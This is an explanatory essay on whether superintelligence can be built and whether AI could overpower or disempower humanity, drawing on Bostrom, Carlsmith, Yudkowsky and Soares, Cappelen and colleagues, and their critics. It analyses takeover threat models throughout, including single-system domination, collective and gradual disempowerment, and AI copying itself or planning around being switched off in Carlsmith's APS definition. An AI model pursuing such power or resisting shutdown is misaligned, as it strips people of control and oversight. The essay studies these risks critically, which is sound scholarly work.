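# Capability premises in the AI risk argument: can superintelligence be built, and could it overpower humanity?

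## What are the two capability premises, and what would make them core or revisable?

The conclusion of the AI risk argument is that artificial intelligence could end humanity or permanently take away its power to shape its own future. Philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers have proposed many versions of the argument, most of which rest on two claims about capability. The feasibility premise is that human technology can produce AI far beyond human ability. The takeover premise is that such AI could overpower or disempower humanity if it tried. People dispute both premises, partly because each has a weak reading that is fairly easy to defend and a strong reading that is not, and the same sentence can express either.

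### The bare argument

Stripped down, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human technology can produce superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence would be able to overpower or disempower humanity if it acted to do so.
3. A superintelligence might have goals that lead it to act that way.
4. So AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it.

Line 3 stands in for a group of premises, which are a separate subject, about what goals an AI system would have and how far its makers could choose or correct them.

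The capability premises alone imply that humanity would depend on a superintelligence, but not that a catastrophe would follow. The best-known statement of the argument is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its publisher, Oxford University Press, summarises the position as saying that humanity's survival would depend on the superintelligence's goals. Bostrom compares this to the situation of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If the superintelligence turned out to be kind, lines 1 and 2 would still be true, and humanity would be unharmed but at its mercy.

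The two premises are also independent. A person can believe that engineers will build a superintelligence but doubt that it could beat a world with armies, police forces and AI systems of its own, or accept that a superintelligence would be unstoppable but think that nobody will ever build one. Evidence against one premise therefore does not affect the other, though the argument set out above fails if either is false.

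### Bostrom's vocabulary

By the definition in *Superintelligence*, the word covers any mind that far outstrips "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The breadth matters. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, and neither does one that beats every human at chess, tax law and protein chemistry. The word "cognitive" matters as well. The definition contains nothing about weapons, money or control over physical things, so there is no contradiction in a superintelligence that could not overpower anybody, and the takeover premise needs an argument of its own. (Strategy and persuasion are presumably among the domains of interest, which may be why the step can feel shorter than it is.)

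The comparison with "humans" is also a little ambiguous, because the word might mean a gifted individual or humanity with its institutions and division of labour. Outperforming an individual is much easier, and a critic of the takeover premise can grant that AI would do so while denying that it would outperform the whole society.

The second term is decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace (2014) defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Whether an advantage is sufficient depends on what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today. Similarly, an advantage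 that would suffice against today's defences might not suffice against those of a world that had lived with powerful AI for a decade.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book, the agency must be strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A singleton could be a world democracy, so it need not be an AI or a tyranny.

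A project that gains a decisive strategic advantage may or may not go on to create a singleton, so Grace asks separately whether a project will attain the advantage and whether it will use it. In the discussion below her summary, a reader, JoshuaFox, suggested that the United States may have held such an advantage when it alone had atomic bombs, and declined to use it. Another reader, Lumifer, doubted that a handful of bombs would have beaten a Soviet Union that had just survived the loss of much of its territory and industry. Neither could settle the question, because it is hard to know whether anyone has the means to dominate the world unless they try. It will be at least as hard to know with AI.

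### Three readings of each premise

"Superintelligence can be built" may mean any of the following.

- *Possible in principle*: no law of physics and no limit on computation rules out a machine that meets Bostrom's definition.
- *Attainable*: human beings could at some date build such a machine, with knowledge, materials and energy that they can actually get hold of.
- *Attainable soon*: they could do it within a span that bears on present decisions, say a few decades at most.

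If superintelligence is attainable soon, then it is attainable, and if it is attainable, then it is possible in principle, but the reverse implications don't hold. A bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland would break no law of physics, for example, yet it may never be within anyone's engineering ability or budget. The readings also depend on different kinds of evidence. Arguments about matter and computation bear on whether superintelligence is possible in principle, while a claim about dates has to draw on trends in research, money and hardware. So a proponent who argues from physics and a critic who argues from disappointing progress can both be right.

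The takeover premise also splits three ways.

- *Single system*: one AI system, with or without a human group behind it, could defeat everyone else, other AI systems included.
- *AI collectively*: the world's AI systems, acting together, could defeat humanity, whether or not any one of them could do it alone.
- *Loss without a contest*: humans could lose their influence step by step, as AI replaces them in work and in decision-making, without anybody fighting anybody. The usual name for this is gradual disempowerment.

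Only the single-system reading involves a decisive strategic advantage, and Grace explains why high capability does not guarantee one. All the copies of an AI program together might be worth more economically than the joint efforts of the rest of humanity, but different owners might control different copies, so that the copies never act as one strategic unit. She regards this as the usual outcome when a new technology arrives. In a guest contribution to the same page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that new technologies typically spread through the whole world before a small group can exploit them, so anyone who expects a decisive strategic advantage needs to explain why AI is unusual. If nobody can explain this, the single-system reading fails, but the collective reading is unaffected because it never depended on one system being far ahead.

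Loss without a contest fits the takeover premise rather awkwardly. The premise is about what AI could do "if it acted to do so", but in this case no system has to act against humanity. The outcome depends on how much people hand over and whether they could ever take it back. Such a loss may not even require AI of superhuman breadth. It belongs with the others because it plays the same role in the argument, linking capable AI to powerless humans.

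The feasibility readings therefore build on one another, so if superintelligence is impossible in principle, all the stronger readings fail too. The takeover readings are closer to a list of alternatives. If the single-system reading fails, an argument that relied on it can use one of the others, but it must then give a different account of how things go wrong. Philosophers of science have a vocabulary for discussing whether revising a theory in this way is a healthy correction or an evasion.

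### Lakatos on what scientists keep and what they change

Most of that vocabulary comes from Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics. Calling AI risk research a research programme in his sense is an interpretation, since he developed the concept to describe physics and chemistry. But people have long applied it to other fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) counts thirty-three papers citing him in the first twenty-five days of 2015, at most ten of them strictly philosophy. The rest included research on international relations and public policy.

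Lakatos thought that scientists can be perfectly rational in keeping a theory despite evidence against it. He was reacting to Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would refute it, and that scientists ought to drop the theory once they make such an observation. The history of science does not fit Popper's account. For example, if the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over the year. Copernicus published in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the earth moves.

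Lakatos argues that, over the long run, scientists judge a series of theories rather than a single theory. The theories in the series share a *hard core*, and he calls the series a research programme. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), the hard core of the Newtonian programme consists of the three laws of mechanics and the law of gravitation.

Those four laws on their own tell an astronomer nothing about tonight's sky. To get a prediction she has to add the positions, masses and velocities of the bodies involved, some optics, and an assumption that nothing else is interfering. These additions are the *protective belt*. Write C for the core, B for the belt and O for the observation they jointly predict. When the prediction fails, the logic runs:

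- If C and B are both true, then O.
- Not O.
- Therefore C and B are not both true.

The inference, which logicians call modus tollens, shows that something in the combination is false but doesn't identify what. Lakatos's *negative heuristic* is the working rule to keep C and look for the mistake in B.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, illustrates this with an imaginary planet, p, that strays slightly from its calculated orbit. The Newtonian supposes that a small unknown planet is pulling on p, calculates where it must be, and asks for a bigger telescope. If the telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the new planet, works out the cloud's properties, and sends up a satellite. If the satellite finds no cloud, he questions the theory behind its instruments. At each stage he replaces one version of the belt with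 another instead of concluding that C is false.

As Lakatos tells it there, this is an outstanding success, because each new belt has consequences that the last one lacked and some of the searches find what the Newtonian predicted. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos tells the story differently. The telescope finds no planet, the satellite finds no cloud, and another satellite fails to find the magnetic field that was supposed to have disturbed the first. The Newtonian then either thinks of yet another hypothesis or lets the matter drop, and the episode is "buried in the dusty volumes of periodicals". The man, the rule and the core are the same in both versions, and when he asks for his second grant, he cannot know which version he is in.

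Both outcomes have occurred in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also drifted in a way Newton's laws didn't explain. An unseen body would have accounted for the drift, but none existed, and the anomaly stood for decades until Einstein's theory of gravitation explained it.

So redirecting blame to the belt is neither good nor bad in itself. Lakatos judged such changes by the new predictions they produce. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts something the previous one did not. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true, even if only now and then. A programme that meets both conditions is *progressive*, and any other is *degenerating*. A change is ad hoc if it removes a difficulty but yields no new testable prediction.

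Lakatos's favourite example of success is Halley's comet. He says that in the late seventeenth century most people saw comets as warnings from an angry God, while a little-known theory of Kepler's had them travelling in straight lines. Neither view gave any reason to expect a comet to return. On Newton's theory some comets move in closed ellipses, and Edmond Halley used observations of a short stretch of one comet's path to calculate when it would return. It did return, after both he and Newton had died. Lakatos gives the interval as seventy-two years and says Halley calculated the return to the minute, but Halley expected the comet of 1682 around the end of 1758, and observers saw it that December. The example still works, because even a rough date was far more than any rival theory could offer.

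His example of degeneration was Marxism. It predicted that the working class would grow absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrially developed society. When neither happened, Marxists explained both failures afterwards by adding to the theory. This is accommodation, which means fitting a theory to facts already known. It is difficult to say how much credit a theory deserves for that.

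Lakatos thought that a new programme may need decades before it predicts anything, and that a degenerating one can recover. He saw nothing dishonest in sticking with a degenerating programme as long as its defenders keep a public record of its failures. Because he allowed so much time, his test gives clear results mainly in hindsight. In a young field, it can show little more than the direction in which the field is moving.

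### Two senses of "core"

When people call a premise of the AI risk argument "core", they may mean either that the conclusion does not follow without it or that its holders refuse to give it up. These are easy to confuse, so we can call the first kind of premise *needed* and the second *protected*. Lakatos's hard core is protected, since he describes it as irrefutable "by the methodological decision of its protagonists". He adds in a footnote that Newton's theory may be refutable in its logical form even though Newtonians rationally treat it as irrefutable.

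Many premises in the protective belt are needed for a prediction but still open to revision. To calculate the path of Uranus, for example, astronomers had to make an assumption about which other planets were pulling on it, but they gave up that assumption as soon as the prediction failed.

The reverse also happens. Descartes held that a fluid whirls the planets round the sun, and this account did not need a motionless earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted to avoid formally contradicting the Church's teaching that the earth does not move, so he defined motion relative to the surrounding fluid, in which the earth sits still.

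Researchers may be willing to give up a capability premise that their argument needs, or may protect one that it does not need. For example, a researcher's argument may depend entirely on the single-system reading, yet she may be ready to abandon that reading, and her conclusion with it, if no AI developer pulls far ahead of the others. Another researcher may be convinced that superintelligence is attainable soon and explain away every missed date, even though he only wants to conclude that AI could disempower humanity at some point, which does not require superintelligence to be attainable soon.

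Each property requires different evidence. We can test whether a premise is needed by deleting it and checking whether the conclusion still follows, which requires only the text of the argument. To find out whether people protect a premise, we have to look at how they responded when a forecast failed, and whether the change they made led to any new prediction. A critic therefore can't establish dogmatism just by showing that the argument fails without the takeover premise, or refute the argument by showing that a proponent is stubborn. On Lakatos's view, some stubbornness is acceptable anyway, because a theory that everyone drops at the first setback never gets a proper trial.

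To tell whether a revision abandons the core, one has to say which claim is the core. Suppose a writer begins with the single-system reading, meets good objections, and moves to loss without a contest. She has given up her core if it was "one system could defeat everyone", but she has only adjusted the belt if it was "AI could leave humanity powerless, one way or another". A broader core is easier to keep but rules out less, and a core that is broad enough faces the charge that no observation could count against it.

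Lakatos gives an example of this from chemistry. William Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, on a scale that sets hydrogen at one. Chlorine's measured weight was 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples and tried for decades to purify them chemically, without success. The discrepancy was resolved only when Ernest Rutherford's school allowed that two pure elements might behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical methods. Lakatos counted this change in the meaning of "pure element" as progress, though it could be called moving the goalposts, because the new meaning pointed to new things to find. He would not accept a change of wording that removes a contradiction but leaves the theory with less content. Moving from one reading of the takeover premise to another can be either kind of change, depending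 on whether the new reading predicts something that the old one did not.

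## How strong a capability claim does each version of the argument need?

The bare argument starts from superintelligence, but some of its defenders start from much less capable AI. Less capable AI is easier to build but also easier to stop, so assuming it makes the feasibility premise easier to defend and the takeover premise harder. Four well-known versions of the argument assume different levels of capability.

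The argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* requires a superintelligence as he defines the term. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, requires a more capable AI. Their description of it as "smarter than humanity collectively", quoted in Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), removes the ambiguity in Bostrom's definition. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires only AI that outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, requires AI with whatever capabilities would let it threaten humanity's survival.

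| Version | The AI it needs | Reading of the feasibility premise | Reading of the takeover premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Superintelligence | Attainable, with no date | Single system |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence that outdoes humanity as a whole | Attainable, with no date | Single system |
| Carlsmith | Better than the best humans at some power-granting tasks, able to plan, and strategically aware | Attainable soon (by 2070) | AI collectively, though one system would also do |
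| Cappelen and colleagues | Able to threaten humanity's survival, whether superintelligent or not | Attainable (within a few thousand years) | Any of the three |

The feasibility readings here are about the AI in the second column, which is not always a superintelligence. A version can therefore make a weak claim about capability and a strong one about timing. Of the four, only Carlsmith sets a deadline, 2070, which he chose because many of his readers should live to see whether he was right. He thinks his main arguments would work without the date, so he needs "attainable soon" only for his probability estimate.

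Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure when superintelligence will be developed. According to Kraus, they claim only that it "will predictably be developed at some point". Their central thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. This conditional could be true even if nobody could ever build one, but then there would be little reason to warn about it.

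Both books mainly describe one AI defeating everyone else. Bostrom thinks an intelligence explosion could give one project the lead it would need. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's chances against such an AI to those of cavalry from 1825 against a modern army.

### Why Carlsmith does not ask for superintelligence

Carlsmith worries about what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An *advanced* system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or political and military strategy. A *planning* system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A *strategically aware* system can work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning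 it off, and uses that understanding in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but isn't strategically aware, because it models only the game.

He wants to identify the systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and such a system doesn't have to be good at everything. Suppose an AI could hack and persuade better than anyone but was a mediocre chemist, lawyer and mathematician. It would not be a superintelligence, but people would be unwise to ignore it if it began copying itself onto other computers. The danger might also come from many systems at once, in which case no single one would need every skill.

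APS systems and superintelligences differ in more than how capable they are, though. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't include planning, so a system that never pursued any objective could be superintelligent without being an APS system.

Carlsmith deliberately keeps the capability claim in his first premise fairly modest. He admits that some APS systems might not be very threatening, even in aggregate, and he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. He also doesn't assume that progress will be fast or sudden, that one developer will get far ahead, or that AI will improve itself explosively. But he points out that an AI that is better than the best individual might still lose to the best human organisations, especially if they have trustworthy AI of their own. He therefore needs a separate premise about whether the AI would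 win.

The two kinds of AI are easy to confuse. People may soon build APS systems without soon building a superintelligence, and an APS system may be stoppable even if a superintelligence would not be. An argument is therefore invalid if it combines the premise that APS systems are feasible with the premise that a superintelligence would take over, even if both premises are true.

### Carlsmith's numbers

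Carlsmith gives six premises, with a rough probability for each:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build APS systems at a price they can afford (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
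5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

Each percentage is his estimate on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

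Most of what he claims about capability is in premises 1 and 5. Somebody who was certain of both, and agreed with him about everything else, would get:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.95 ≈ 0.198, or about 20%.

Treating premise 1 alone as certain would raise his total to 8%, and treating premise 5 alone as certain would raise it to 13%, so his doubts about takeover lower the total more than his doubts about feasibility. If both premises were certain, the chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070 would still be about 80%. The biggest reason is that he thinks premise 3 is more likely false than true.

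Premise 5 requires much more of AI systems than premise 4. He estimates that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. AI could therefore satisfy premise 4 while doing a small fraction of the damage of a pandemic that left humans firmly in charge. To satisfy premise 5, AI systems would then have to permanently take power from nearly everyone, though they could do so collectively, without any one system ruling the world.

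Their success depends on the opposition as well as their own abilities. Carlsmith thinks alarming failures might lead people to recall products, pass laws and sign international agreements, and he notes that countries have held back from nuclear power and human cloning. But governments have known about climate change for decades without stopping it, and careful AI developers may fall behind reckless ones.

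So premise 5 is not just the takeover premise in other words. The takeover premise is about what AI would be able to do, while premise 5 is about what it will actually manage. A person might be sure that advanced AI could beat humanity and yet give premise 5 only 70%, because she expects people to shut down the dangerous systems while they are still weak. Raising premise 5 to 100% assumes that humans fail to respond as well as that AI is strong, so the 20% figure may exaggerate how much depends on capability. (Premise 4 complicates this, since part of Carlsmith's doubt about it is that the systems may be too limited to do so much damage.)

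These figures are uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses for the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5% (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20), though his familiarity with the first version may have influenced the result. He regards his estimate as a lower bound because AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises were false.

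In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Changing premise 1 alone could not have raised the total above 8%, so he had probably become more worried about something besides how soon people could build these systems.

### Capability by definition

Cappelen and colleagues use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They define "extremely powerful" as having the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, so their first premise combines the feasibility premise with most of the takeover premise. The second covers the AI's goals and whether people could detect and disable it in time. Someone who expects engineers to build a superintelligence, but thinks it could never seriously threaten humanity, therefore has to reject the first premise.

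Their standard of destruction is fairly strict. It covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a world that AI governs but where people keep a good deal of freedom in their private lives, though many would call that disempowerment.

In one version of the argument, the AI doesn't have to be superintelligent. Millions of AIs of roughly human ability, in control of much of the economy and of weapons systems, might come into conflict with humans and destroy them. This version requires less capability, but human-level AIs would probably have that much control only if people gave it to them, so the argument also needs a claim about how much people will hand over to AI.

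In a later reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the definition very broadly. They would count even fairly weak AI as powerful enough to threaten humanity if it led to human extinction over hundreds of years. This makes their first premise hard to refute by pointing to what AI does badly, but also hard to test in advance, because nobody can be sure which systems are powerful in this sense until they see what happens.

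### Two ways AI might never become that powerful

Cappelen and colleagues turn the argument round and ask how humanity might survive. They call each answer a survival story and concentrate on four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity.
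- *Oversight*: AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Only the two plateaus contradict the first premise. The authors treat the stories as successive layers of protection and estimate the chance that each works if the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. That probability falls to 0.01% if each layer has a 90% chance, and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. These figures are illustrations rather than the authors' own estimates, but they do conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

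In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept a fifth story, in which well-behaved AI systems restrain the others. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of failing would halve the 6.25% to about 3%. They also agree that their method gives only an upper bound, since humanity might survive in some way they haven't thought of, though they doubt it overestimates the risk by much.

One argument for a technical plateau is that superintelligence makes no sense, because intelligence is a bundle of different abilities rather than one quantity that can keep growing. Cappelen and colleagues mention Bostrom's answer, which is to imagine a mind that thinks the same thoughts as a human a trillion times faster. They also reply, more simply, that if large numbers of human-level AIs would be dangerous enough, proving superintelligence impossible would not establish a technical plateau, because the barrier would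 have to stop AI well short of superintelligence.

They doubt that such a barrier exists, citing the predictable improvements from more computing power and the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. They think sceptics' objections, that larger language models will not learn to plan or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on, may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years. This is a fair answer in their case, because the plateau they consider has to last for millennia. It wouldn't help Carlsmith defend his premise 1, which requires APS systems to be feasible by 2070.

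A ban might forbid only AI systems more powerful than today's, or all machine learning, or even computer programming. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. When they wrote, there was no general agreement that AI threatens human survival. Governments and companies also have strong reasons to want better AI. Even if they all thought building it was too dangerous, any that stopped would have to worry that rivals would carry on.

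An accident might change this if it was serious, AI had clearly caused it, and developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. The authors' precedents include the Hindenburg disaster, which they think ended the development of airships, and the accidents that made nuclear reactors harder to build. But they acknowledge that none of these precedents has shaped a technology for anywhere near a thousand years, so they are not sure a ban would protect humanity in the long run.

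If a ban held, their first premise would be false, because that premise is that AI *will* become extremely powerful. The feasibility premise, that human technology *can* produce superintelligence, would be unaffected. They note that a cultural plateau does not imply that such AI is impossible in principle, and they estimate the chance of a ban on the assumption that the technical plateau has failed, meaning that no scientific barrier prevents such AI.

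A ban is more fragile than a scientific barrier because it has to be enforced, and a ban on something feasible can fail as soon as one capable group breaks it. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. This is consistent with their belief that superintelligence is attainable, since the treaty would have no purpose if it were not.

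## Can AI far beyond human ability be built at all?

The usual reason for thinking that superintelligence is attainable starts from the human brain:

1. The brain is a physical system, and it produces human intelligence.
2. An artificial machine could do whatever the brain does to produce intelligence, or something that works as well.
3. The brain evolved under limits that do not apply to machines.
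4. Without those limits, machines could think far better than people do.

### From brains to machines

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects step 1. Even critics who think human-level AI is impossible accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Human-level intelligence is therefore physically possible, and it can run on about twenty watts, as the brain does. But step 1 leaves open whether a computer could have such intelligence and whether engineers could find the right arrangement of matter.

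Step 2 usually rests on the idea that thinking is a kind of computation, which any general-purpose computer can carry out if it has enough memory and time. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that no real computer has unlimited memory or time, and that the material a computation runs on affects what it can do quickly. He thinks only something like wet brain tissue will ever think in a very human way, and that making such tissue would cost more than making a human. He may be right about human-like thought, but he also notes that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and step 2 needs only a machine that gets the results, however it does so.

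Step 3 is about the conditions under which the human brain evolved. It had to fit through the birth canal and run on the food a forager could find. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, and that nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 120 metres a second. Natural selection also rewarded having descendants rather than proving theorems. It would therefore be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were the most that physics allows. But this argument doesn't establish how much would be gained by lifting each limit. Elephants and sperm whales, for example, have much bigger brains than ours but are not more intelligent.

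The advantages of machines in step 4 are easier to assess one at a time. A program that thought like a person but a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Anyone with the hardware can copy a trained program, whereas each new surgeon needs more than a decade of training. Developers can also alter a program, test it and undo the change, and they can give it more hardware than would fit in a skull.

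All this assumes that somebody has already built human-level software. If so, running it faster and making copies would probably be enough to take it far beyond any individual in most intellectual work, though not obviously beyond humanity, which already has eight billion brains working in parallel. It is harder to say whether machines could think better than humans, rather than just faster. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but there is no known example of intelligence far above that level.

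### Intelligence is not one quantity

Kelly thinks that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Zoologists have no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. People who picture intelligence as a line from small animals up to geniuses find it easy to extend the line upwards, but Kelly expects AI to be different from us rather than above us.

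He adds an engineer's rule that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialists. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of criticism in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, citing the computer scientist Ernest Davis's paper *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence* as an example. They agree that intelligence isn't one quantity, that more of it may not always bring more power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they say that animal intelligence isn't one quantity either, and humans are still plainly far ahead of chimpanzees.

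Bostrom's definition doesn't require intelligence to fall on a single scale, because it compares performance domain by domain. An AI that greatly outperformed people at ninety-five skills out of a hundred would come close to meeting it, even if those skills couldn't be combined into one score. Kelly's rule about trade-offs is a better objection, but it applies when skills compete for the same scarce resource, and a data centre has far more resources to divide than a brain. A system could also pass each job to a specialist program. In 2026 one language model can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, which took separate programs in 2017, so the trade-off seems weaker than Kelly expected.

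Kelly also asks why the limit on intelligence should be far above us. He says temperature, speed and space are all finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and we might already be at the maximum. But the premise doesn't require infinite intelligence. Light travels at the maximum possible speed, which is about ten million times faster than a cheetah. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the existence of limits is no reason to expect one close to the human range. It is reasonable to presume that the limit on intelligence isn't close to that range, but nobody has measured where it is.

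### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use a theorem to argue against the claim that engineers are bound to reach human-level AI soon by training programs on data. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is computation, so they do not dispute the "possible in principle" reading.

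They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. From these she must find a program that behaves roughly as people do. The theorem assumes that:

- some program that does the job exists, because human thinking is a computation;
- each situation s is a string of n bits, and the human-like responses to it form a set B_s within a finite set B of possible behaviours;
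- her data are free of error, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented;
- her program may not be longer than some limit K;
- D may be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently.

Her target is very low. With some non-negligible probability, she must find a program A that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

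The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, that is guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some short, efficient program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that most experts believe have no efficient solution.

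Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could feed it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program did better than a coin flip, she would know that a perfect program existed, and if repeated attempts all failed, she could be fairly sure that none did. She would then have an efficient solution to a problem that supposedly has none, so no such method can exist.

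Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the time and data needed become astronomical for situations of realistic complexity. They conclude that any AI engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, rejects the last assumption on the list. He agrees that the proof can work if D may be almost anything. But in the story about Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour, which is highly structured. People playing chess, for example, mostly obey the rules. The proof shows that every efficient learner fails on some distribution, but not that it fails on human behaviour. Requiring that a computer can sample D efficiently doesn't help much, because D could still include strings that no human would produce.

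He shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no program can learn to classify those photographs, although programs have done this since 2012. It would even show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Defenders of the theorem could try to find parts of human behaviour that are unlearnable, since people with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms. Guerzhoy mentions someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key. Nobody could learn to predict the output without seeing the key, but this isn't an interesting limit on AI. A repaired proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of real learning methods, some of which suit the problem at hand. Convolutional networks, for instance, seem to learn easily from natural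 images because of how they are built.

Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. Even a repaired theorem would be about imitating humans. A chess program that beats every human plays moves that humans would not, so its strength could make it do badly on Dr. Ingenia's test. The theorem might therefore rule out machines that behave like humans, and with them one popular way of training AI, without ruling out machines that surpass us.

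### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), go much further. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They don't think engineers will ever match even the general intelligence of a crow. Their argument, slightly shortened, is:

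1. The only way to build human-level AI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

Complex systems in this sense include the weather and the stock market. Their parts and boundaries change, energy keeps flowing through them, and small differences can have large effects later. Landgrebe and Smith keep their core argument in the book's second edition.

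The computer scientist William Rapaport denies that Landgrebe and Smith have proved line 3. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) argues that they need to show that nobody could ever model complex systems, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody now knows how. For the stronger claim, they rely on the opinion of great physicists, such as Feynman and Heisenberg, that the necessary mathematics will never exist. They have nothing like Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, which shows that assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction.

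Rapaport also questions whether the model needs to be so good. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious ones than they do. All models leave things out, and a mind that tried to consider everything would never act.

Line 2 is ambiguous, as Simon (2023) shows with the example of hurricanes in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. Meteorologists can't predict to the square mile where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may never be possible to copy a particular person's brain, but an AI builder only wants to make a new system that is intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that human intelligence depends on the brain's complexity, so an intelligent machine would have to be just as complex. Simon isn't sure that intelligence does depend on this complexity, and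 he thinks digital systems can have most of the relevant features anyway. Neural networks in training already show some of them.

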